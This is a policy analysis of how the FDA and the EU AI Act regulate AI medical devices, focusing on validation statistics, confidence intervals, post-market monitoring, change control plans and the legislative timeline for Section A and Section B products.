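Before adjustment, devices with no clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Most of the difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, they estimate that the chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Missing information raised the rate of recall by a factor of 1.39, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) is consistent with no effect. Combining software with hardware raised the rate by a factor of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66).

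The adjustment may also remove part of the effect that Ren and colleagues wanted to measure. They held constant the problems that users and manufacturers had reported after sale, but poor validation may lead to those problems, which may then lead to recalls. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 characteristics, the data are too limited to determine the size of the effect. A link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but 2.8 is probably too high an estimate of what clinical testing would prevent.

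"Clinical study" is also a loose category. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, and the study's design was reported for only four of them.

Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm, because a manufacturer recalls only what someone has noticed. A classifier that misses one patient in five may never appear in recall records if nobody notices the misses. Trials that follow patients would reveal more, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* finds almost no such trials. The IDx-DR trial compared the software's output with expert gradings from the same visit and did not follow patients to see whether they kept more of their sight.

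## The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices

IDx-DR used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Most other AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares its device with an existing product. That product need not contain AI, as long as the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective.

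On all these routes, FDA staff have to judge evidence about a trained model. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published on 7 January 2025, explains what manufacturers should submit. Like the agency's other guidance, it makes nonbinding recommendations.

### Validation, risk and data

In its draft guidance, the FDA uses "validation" in the engineering sense and asks manufacturers not to use the word for tuning a model. Training, tuning and internal testing count as development, and "test data" means only the data used to check the device after development. The FDA took its definition of validation from a regulation that it largely replaced with the international standard ISO 13485 in February 2026, so the final guidance will need new references.

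The testing a manufacturer has to do depends on the software's role in the decision. If the software works largely alone, the model's own accuracy matters most. If it helps a doctor interpret scans, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software.

For risk assessment, the FDA refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 and AAMI's 2022 report on machine learning. The FDA pays particular attention to risks from information that users lack or misunderstand, such as when a doctor doesn't know that the software performs worse on one subtype of a disease. It warns that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it. Guide 51 also ranks information low among the ways to reduce risk.

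The FDA's recommendations on data are meant to prevent a model from passing its tests for the wrong reasons. If most training photographs of melanoma include a ruler, the model may learn to recognise rulers, and test photographs with the same flaw won't reveal this. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers may remove poor records from the training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use.

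Manufacturers should also describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. If expert graders mislabel 5% of patients, a perfect classifier will appear to mislabel the same 5%.

### Error rates and single outputs

Most of what the FDA recommends on uncertainty concerns error rates across patients, and much less of it concerns how far anyone can trust one patient's result:

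| Recommendation in the draft | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Give confidence intervals with all performance estimates | Error rate across patients |
| Report results by age, sex, race, disease severity, site and equipment | Error rate within each group |
| Describe uncertainty in the reference standard and disagreement between clinicians | How accurately anyone can measure the error rate |
| Keep test data away from developers, because leaks make true performance uncertain | Error rate across patients |
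| Analyse the inputs that the software rejects | Error rate across patients |
| Include a monitoring plan, which may reduce uncertainty during review | Error rate over time |
| Study repeatability and reproducibility where feasible | How much one patient's output varies when someone repeats the test |
| Explain any calibration of the model's output | Whether an individual score matches the observed risk |
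| Tell users about gaps in the training data, such as few patients with a rare form of a disease | A single output, when the software suggests that rare form |
| Describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" in the public summary, where applicable | Unclear; could be either |

The FDA does not generally accept a main analysis of error rates based on point estimates alone. Manufacturers typically have to set a performance goal in advance and compare it with the limit of a 95% confidence interval, as the IDx-DR trial did with its minimum of 75%. They need enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically significant result only if they make a specific claim about that subgroup.

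The intervals must also account for repeated measurements from the same patient. Suppose a classifier finds disease in 90% of 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 patients. Treating the photographs as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. If errors on photographs of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 photographs provide about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the interval widens to plus or minus 4.4 points.

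Software that rejects poor images can also distort the results. The FDA compares two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more images than app B. App A may appear more accurate because many of the images it rejects are difficult but usable.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model detects it in 95% of 800 easy images and 60% of 200 hard ones. App B accepts every image and detects 88% of cases. App A rejects 150 of the hard images and detects 93% of the cases it accepts. The FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected case as an error, which would lower app A's detection rate to 79%.

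Repeatability is close agreement between measurements repeated by the same operator with the same device, and reproducibility is agreement when the operator or device changes. Studies of both can reveal, for instance, that a phone app's answer changes with the lighting. Like the repeat tests of IDx-DR, they can't detect an answer that is consistently wrong.

Calibration would be more informative about a single result than an overall measure such as sensitivity, but the FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers only to explain any calibration they have done. For devices that produce a risk score, it lists calibration plots as one of several possible methods. The draft comes closest to requiring a public statement about individual outputs when it asks for the confidence level of predictions, but a manufacturer could read that as asking for the confidence interval around the device's sensitivity.

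None of these recommendations requires a device to show a clinician how reliable a particular result is. Omitting this information makes some sense, because an uncalibrated score could lend credibility to a wrong result. But the omission also leaves the clinician with no way to identify a borderline case. If a manufacturer does add a metric or heat map to explain an output, the FDA wants evidence that it does not mislead users.

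### What a clinician would see

A model card is a short, standard summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. The FDA doesn't require one but includes a completed example for an invented product. The software analyses a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. A clinician reading the card would find:

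| Item | Entry on the example card |
|---|---|
| Use | Screening people over 22; a negative result should not rule out more tests for a high-risk patient |
| Test data | 25,000 patients at five US health systems, none with a pacemaker |
| Sensitivity | 84% (82.9% to 85%) |
| Specificity | 83% (82.5% to 83.5%) |
| Positive results that are correct | 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%) |
| Negative results that are correct | 95.4% (95.1% to 95.7%) |
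| Known gap | Only 10% of participants were under 40 |

The summary that contains the card also puts the results in plain language. Of 1,000 patients, 200 would have the disease. The software would flag 168 of them, along with 136 healthy people.

The software gives one of three messages: that the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, that the disease is unlikely, or that the ECG failed a quality check. The quality check is a form of abstention. The other two messages, like IDx-DR's results, include no probability, and the narrow intervals on the card describe only averages.

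The averages may not apply to the clinics that need the software most. The card describes the benefit as screening where heart imaging may not be available, but everyone in the study had an ultrasound scan of the heart within 30 days of the ECG, probably because a doctor already had a reason to order one. In the study, 20% of patients had the disease. If only 5% of patients at a clinic without heart imaging had it, about 21% of positive results would be correct instead of 55%.

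The example has weaknesses that a manufacturer should not copy. The FDA concludes that the new device is better than an older one because its sensitivity is 87%, compared with 82% (interval 78% to 85%) for the older device. But the 87% comes from the development data. In the later validation study, the new device's sensitivity was 84%, which is within the older device's interval, so the improvement is not established. The FDA itself advises evaluating a device and its comparator on the same patients.

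The summary also lists "Hospital A and Hospital B" as the source of the training data and sites A to E as the validation sites. If the letters refer to the same hospitals, 41% of the validation patients came from sites that supplied training data, contrary to the FDA's recommendation.

The subgroup results have placeholders instead of confidence intervals, although the FDA tells manufacturers to include real ones. The smallest racial group, for example, makes up 0.3% of the study, or 75 people, of whom about 15 would have the disease. If the device detected 13 of those 15, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 60% to 98%. At site B, 51.4% of positive results were correct, with an interval of roughly 49% to 54%. The study as a whole met its target of a lower limit of at least 50%, but site B alone would not have.

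### Monitoring after sale

Patients, diseases and equipment change, so the FDA accepts that testing before sale may not control every risk. It recommends that manufacturers look for shifts in the input data, corrupted records and changes in how people use the device, and plan how they will respond. The FDA generally does not require manufacturers to submit this plan for a 510(k) device, the route most AI devices take to market. It can, however, make a plan part of the rules for a new type of device under De Novo or a condition of premarket approval.

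In the Disease X example, each hospital collects data for a month before using the software on all its patients. The software calculates its own performance every six months and sends an email if the result is outside the expected range. The example doesn't specify where the software gets the correct diagnoses for this calculation. As in retinal screening, missed cases would be the hardest errors to count, because many patients with a negative result won't get a heart scan.

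### Changing a model after authorisation

Retraining can fix a problem that monitoring has found, but a significant change to a device may need a new submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer get permission for specified changes in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (Healthcare IT News, *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*) and reissued it in August 2025. A separate guidance on PCCPs for all medical devices was among the top priorities in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

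For the invented retinal classifier, a plan for one change might contain:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the same network with photographs from a second type of camera; the disease, the patients and the possible answers stay the same |
| Test protocol | Test the finished model once on 600 new patients with the disease and 1,400 without it, from clinics that supplied no training data, using the new camera |
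| Acceptance criterion | The lower 95% confidence limit is at least 85% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity; otherwise the old version stays in use |

The model must find about 528 of the 600 patients with the disease, or 88%, to meet the sensitivity criterion. If it passes both parts, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. The plan would not cover detecting a second eye disease. A fuller plan would also require checking that the retrained model still works with the old camera.

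The words "once" and "new" in the protocol matter. Suppose the retrained model fails, so the developers adjust it and test it again on the same 600 patients, and keep going until a version passes. Even if every version has a true sensitivity of exactly 85%, the best result rises with the number of attempts:

| Versions tested | Expected best result | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
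| 1 | 85.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 19% |
| 20 | 87.7% | 34% |

These figures assume that the versions make independent errors. Versions of one network share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. But the effect can be much larger if the developers look at which patients each version missed and adjust the next one accordingly, because the test patients then serve as training data.

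A manufacturer that expects several attempts can set a stricter criterion at the start. For five attempts, it could use a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, which would raise the pass mark only from about 528 patients to about 533. This correction works only if the developers don't see the individual results. If they do, the manufacturer needs new patients for each attempt, which costs more but also provides evidence about current patients.

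In the 2025 draft, the FDA warns against adjusting a model "opportunistically" after seeing test results. It asks manufacturers to set their analysis plan in advance, record which version of the model they tested, and control the overall chance of a false pass when they make several comparisons.

### Status of the draft

The draft had received 48 submissions when comments closed in April 2025, and some commenters questioned whether it should cover every kind of AI, according to *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, by the insurer Medmarc. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major trade associations argued that the draft partly repeated existing guidance. Their objection has some merit, since many of the statistical recommendations apply to any diagnostic test, but the advice on rejected images and on separating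 training sites from test sites is more specific to trained models.

The FDA put the final version of its guidance on AI-enabled devices on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which covers documents it would publish if resources allowed. The guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The target for the final version is now September 2027. The only new draft on that list is guidance on generative AI.

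### Generative AI devices

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. A patient can ask such a device almost anything, and it may answer the same question differently each time. The usual way to estimate an error rate is to test a device on a representative sample, but the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing ...", according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

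The FDA set out possible alternatives in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. Its web page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy.

The FDA's discussion paper sorts device functions by what the device does and by how severe the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale runs from giving general information, through directing someone to act and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the device only provides information.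 Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction count as less directive.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device-regulation specialist's analysis, compares the grid's axes to probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is only partial, because a device's independence affects the chance that a wrong output leads to harm but not the chance that the output is wrong. A device's position on the grid therefore determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs, and that evidence has to show how often the device errs.

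The FDA is considering collecting that evidence in a way similar to how doctors are assessed. A manufacturer would first run the finished device through standard benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical settings. This could range from tests on past patient records to a prospective trial. "Shadow deployment", in which the device processes real cases but staff do not see its answers, falls between the two.

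One of the ten proposed groups of benchmarks covers calibration, uncertainty and when to defer to a clinician. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. This group addresses single outputs much more directly than the 2025 draft does. Another group tests whether answers stay consistent over repeated runs and rewordings of a question. A benchmark covers only the questions in it, so a device that signals uncertainty appropriately on those questions may not do so with an unusual patient.

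### Less certainty before sale

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if manufacturers monitor their devices more closely after sale (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for drift.

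Innolitics supports requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. The firm's clients would benefit from lower costs, but its point about testing a single version is sound, especially for a model that changes often.

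Patients bear the risk while monitoring gathers evidence. Suppose a device fails to recognise an emergency in one conversation in 1,000, patients have 50,000 conversations with it a month, and clinicians review a random 200 of them. The clinicians would have an 18% chance of seeing such a failure in any given month. On average they would find the first after more than five months, by which time the device would have made over 250 of these errors. Monitoring suits common or mild errors better than rare, severe ones, so the FDA could reasonably restrict its reliance on monitoring to functions whose errors have limited consequences.

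Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade. Its guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but Lenz's firm has found the agency reluctant to rely on this. Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set design requirements, and therefore pass marks, for a device whose outputs vary. The agency might also need new legal powers for some of the monitoring.

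The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them. It warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

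The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, identifies an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the medical content. This design avoids much of the uncertainty because the model does not make the medical decision.

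Manufacturers that rely heavily on a language model often use one from another company, which may update it without warning. A manufacturer can't apply a predetermined change control plan to a change it doesn't know about. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates, but acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Until they do, a manufacturer could require a fixed version in its contract or rerun its benchmarks often enough to notice a change.

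## The EU AI Act: one law, two routes for cars and medical devices

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets binding requirements for AI it classes as high-risk, including on residual risk and accuracy. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for AI in cars and medical devices do not apply yet. Under the current text, a retinal classifier will have to meet them directly from August 2028, while a pedestrian detector will have to meet them only as far as the EU writes them into its vehicle rules.

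### Section A and Section B

Article 6(1) of the Act classes an AI system as high-risk when two conditions hold. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need assessment by an outside body before sale.

The retinal classifier is a product in its own right, because software that diagnoses disease is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a manufacturer of software that informs diagnostic decisions needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Software in the lowest risk class usually doesn't need one, so it is not high-risk by this route. The pedestrian detector is a safety component of a car, and a car needs type approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle model before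 the manufacturer sells it.

Both products are therefore high-risk, but Annex I lists their laws in different sections. Medical device law is in Section A, so the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. Vehicle law is in Section B, so almost none of the Act applies directly.

| | Retinal classifier | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Product law | Medical Device Regulation | Vehicle type-approval and general safety regulations |
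| Place in Annex I | Section A | Section B |
| The Act's technical requirements | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Apply only through vehicle rules, with no deadline |
| Who checks | Notified body | Type-approval authority |
| Testing in real conditions before sale | Possible under the Act and device law | Possible where a member state has set up a framework |

For Section B products, the Act mainly amends other laws. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules under the vehicle laws for AI safety components, the Act's technical requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, not on carmakers, and the Commission could take a requirement into account without copying it.

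### A later start

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the standards manufacturers need were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postpone those demands.

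If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the start date, it can keep selling that product without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This exemption gives manufacturers an incentive not to retrain ML components. Suppose clinics switch to a new camera and the retinal classifier starts to miss more disease. Retraining it could fix the problem, but might count as a significant design change, which would bring in all the Act's requirements at once. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining counts.

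### What the Act requires on risk and accuracy

The Omnibus left the four articles most relevant to model uncertainty unchanged:

| Article | What the manufacturer must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and overall, is acceptable; test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance | How much risk is acceptable and how certain a test result must be |
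| 13, information for users | State the accuracy that users can expect and the known circumstances that may affect it | Whether to give a range |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it | Whether to show how reliable each output is |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it, maintain it over the product's life, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | What level is appropriate |

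None of these articles requires a confidence bound, a calibrated score or any other measure of uncertainty. The closest requirement is Article 9's "probabilistic thresholds". The FDA and ISO also want pass marks set in advance, but a poor model can pass if the threshold has no confidence level.

Suppose a manufacturer decides that its classifier must find at least 85% of patients with the disease, and tests it on 100 of them. A classifier with a true sensitivity of only 80% would find 85 or more about one time in eight. If the manufacturer instead required the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval to reach 85%, the classifier would have to find at least 93 of the 100, and the 80% classifier would pass less than one time in 1,000. Both rules use a probabilistic threshold, and Article 9 doesn't specify which to use.

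The same problem affects the declared accuracy. Suppose one manufacturer's device detects the disease in 87 of 100 patients who have it, and another's detects it in 8,700 of 10,000. Both manufacturers can declare a sensitivity of 87%, although the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 93% for the first device and 86.3% to 87.7% for the second. A clinic comparing the two sets of instructions could not tell which estimate is more precise unless the manufacturers also published their sample sizes.

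A strict assessor could still ask for confidence intervals, because an accuracy claim based on 100 patients is weak evidence of an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and device law separately requires the manufacturer to evaluate clinical evidence. The Act allows assessors to ask for intervals but does not require them to, so two notified bodies could treat the same test differently.

### The retinal classifier's route

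Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, so the manufacturer does not need a second certificate from another organisation. Existing device notified bodies may do this if their national authority has already checked their independence and competence against the Act's criteria. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

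Article 9 also lets the manufacturer combine the Act's risk management with the process it already runs under ISO 14971. The two overlap heavily, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. If the classifier misses disease more often in patients with darker eyes, the manufacturer would have to consider the unequal treatment as well as the resulting loss of sight.

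MDCG 2025-6, published in June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board, treats the two laws as complementary and encourages manufacturers to keep one quality system and one set of technical documents. It predates the Omnibus, so the dates it gives are outdated. The Commission must now publish further guidelines on applying the two laws together by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

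The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15, so it could affect every requirement in the table above. Risk management is an obvious candidate, since device law already requires it. Limiting the rules on training data would be harder to justify, because the MDR has no such rules.

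Article 14 requires that the nurse be able to overrule a negative result, but if the classifier, like IDx-DR, gives no probability with its result, the nurse can't tell when to do so. The manufacturer could still argue that training, clear instructions and a warning against over-reliance satisfy Article 14.

### The pedestrian detector's route

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that a product uses only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. A pedestrian detector therefore stays in the high-risk class even if the carmaker calls it driver assistance, while software that adjusts the seats would normally fall outside that class.

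The classification has little immediate effect. EU law already requires new cars to have emergency braking that responds to pedestrians, and UN Regulation No. 152 contains the tests. A car drives towards a dummy on a track and has to brake in time. This tests the whole chain from camera to brakes, not just the detector. But it doesn't cover the training data, and a few runs on a track, like SMIRK's 25 simulated scenarios, can rule out only high failure rates.

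For fully automated vehicles, EU law gives type-approval authorities a starting figure for acceptable risk, which Article 9 of the AI Act does not give notified bodies. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable residual risk and suggests one death per ten million hours of operation. This figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer can justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing directly that vehicles meet it at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. UN Regulation No. 185 adds an assessment of the manufacturer's safety case.

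Products under Section B are therefore still regulated, but vehicle law does not yet contain the Act's requirements on data, declared accuracy and oversight for the ML component itself. In its recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union expects Section B laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

The EU set firmer terms for factory machinery than for vehicles. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it also requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to machinery law. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. The vehicle laws contain no such instruction or deadline.

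A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in Section B products under real conditions, such as on public roads. A state that does so must notify the Commission of its framework, and the company must agree a test plan with the authority. Uber had no formal safety plan for its test cars in Tempe, so a compulsory test plan would be a real safeguard. These tests are officially meant to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles don't yet bind the carmaker.

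### The missing standards

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" are normal in EU product law, which leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. The manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. The standards on accuracy and risk could therefore determine in practice whether companies report confidence intervals.

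The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development, including the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228) and on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2).

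A quality-management standard can require a company to record how it tests a model, but it doesn't specify how many patients the test needs. No published harmonised standard under the Act yet specifies whether manufacturers should report a confidence interval, check calibration or give an uncertainty with each output. The final text of the accuracy standard could still require any of these.

The standard is unlikely to set a single pass mark, because the Act covers products as different as retinal classifiers and software that ranks job applicants. A useful standard could still require every declared accuracy figure to be reported with an interval, the number of independent cases and the test conditions. This would take little extra work, since the manufacturer already has the data. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the Act and the product laws,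 and those standards could address medical tests in more detail.

### Duplication or a gap

Manufacturers think medical devices belong in Section B. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of a company whose software helps pathologists detect cancer. The company must already demonstrate clinical validity, manage safety over the product's life and monitor it after sale. The association thinks a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

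Health Action International, a health advocacy group, warned members of the European Parliament in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that moving medical devices to Section B would leave them with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk obligations. The group believes that copying the Act's requirements into device law would not solve the problem.

The manufacturers' complaint about procedure has weakened, because the amended Article 43 provides for one assessment by one notified body. Their complaint about content is stronger where both laws require the same thing, such as risk management or monitoring. But the pathology example doesn't show that the laws are equivalent, because device law requires evidence that the software works for patients, while the AI Act also regulates the data used to develop it and the accuracy figures that users receive. A clinical study may not reveal that the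 training images came from one hospital, particularly if the study took place there too.

The critics' strongest evidence is that cars have been in Section B since 2024 with no deadline for corresponding requirements. Machinery is evidence for the other side, because a product can move to Section B and still receive AI requirements by a fixed date. Moving medical devices to Section B would protect patients about as well as the Act does only if device law gained equivalent requirements before the Act's requirements stopped applying.

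Parliament initially sided with the manufacturers. In March 2026 it argued that the Act's obligations could be less stringent for products that sectoral laws already regulate (the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Medical Device Network (2026) reports that Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March to move device law to Section B. It quotes an observer who welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe. The association now calls the revision of device law the "critical vehicle" for its concerns.

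### The reform of device law

That revision began before the Omnibus was finished. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, would simplify the rules for medical devices and change their place in Annex I of the AI Act. Its main purpose is to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to a European Parliament summary (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that the proposal would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

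Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)). The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, welcomes some of the Council's changes but warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower AI safety requirements (*Medizinprodukte*). Its members earn money from such checks. It suggests lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

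Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. If they move medical devices to Section B and the change takes effect before 2 August 2028, Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 will never apply directly to the retinal classifier. Its manufacturer will then have to declare an accuracy figure or test against preset thresholds only if the revised device law requires it.
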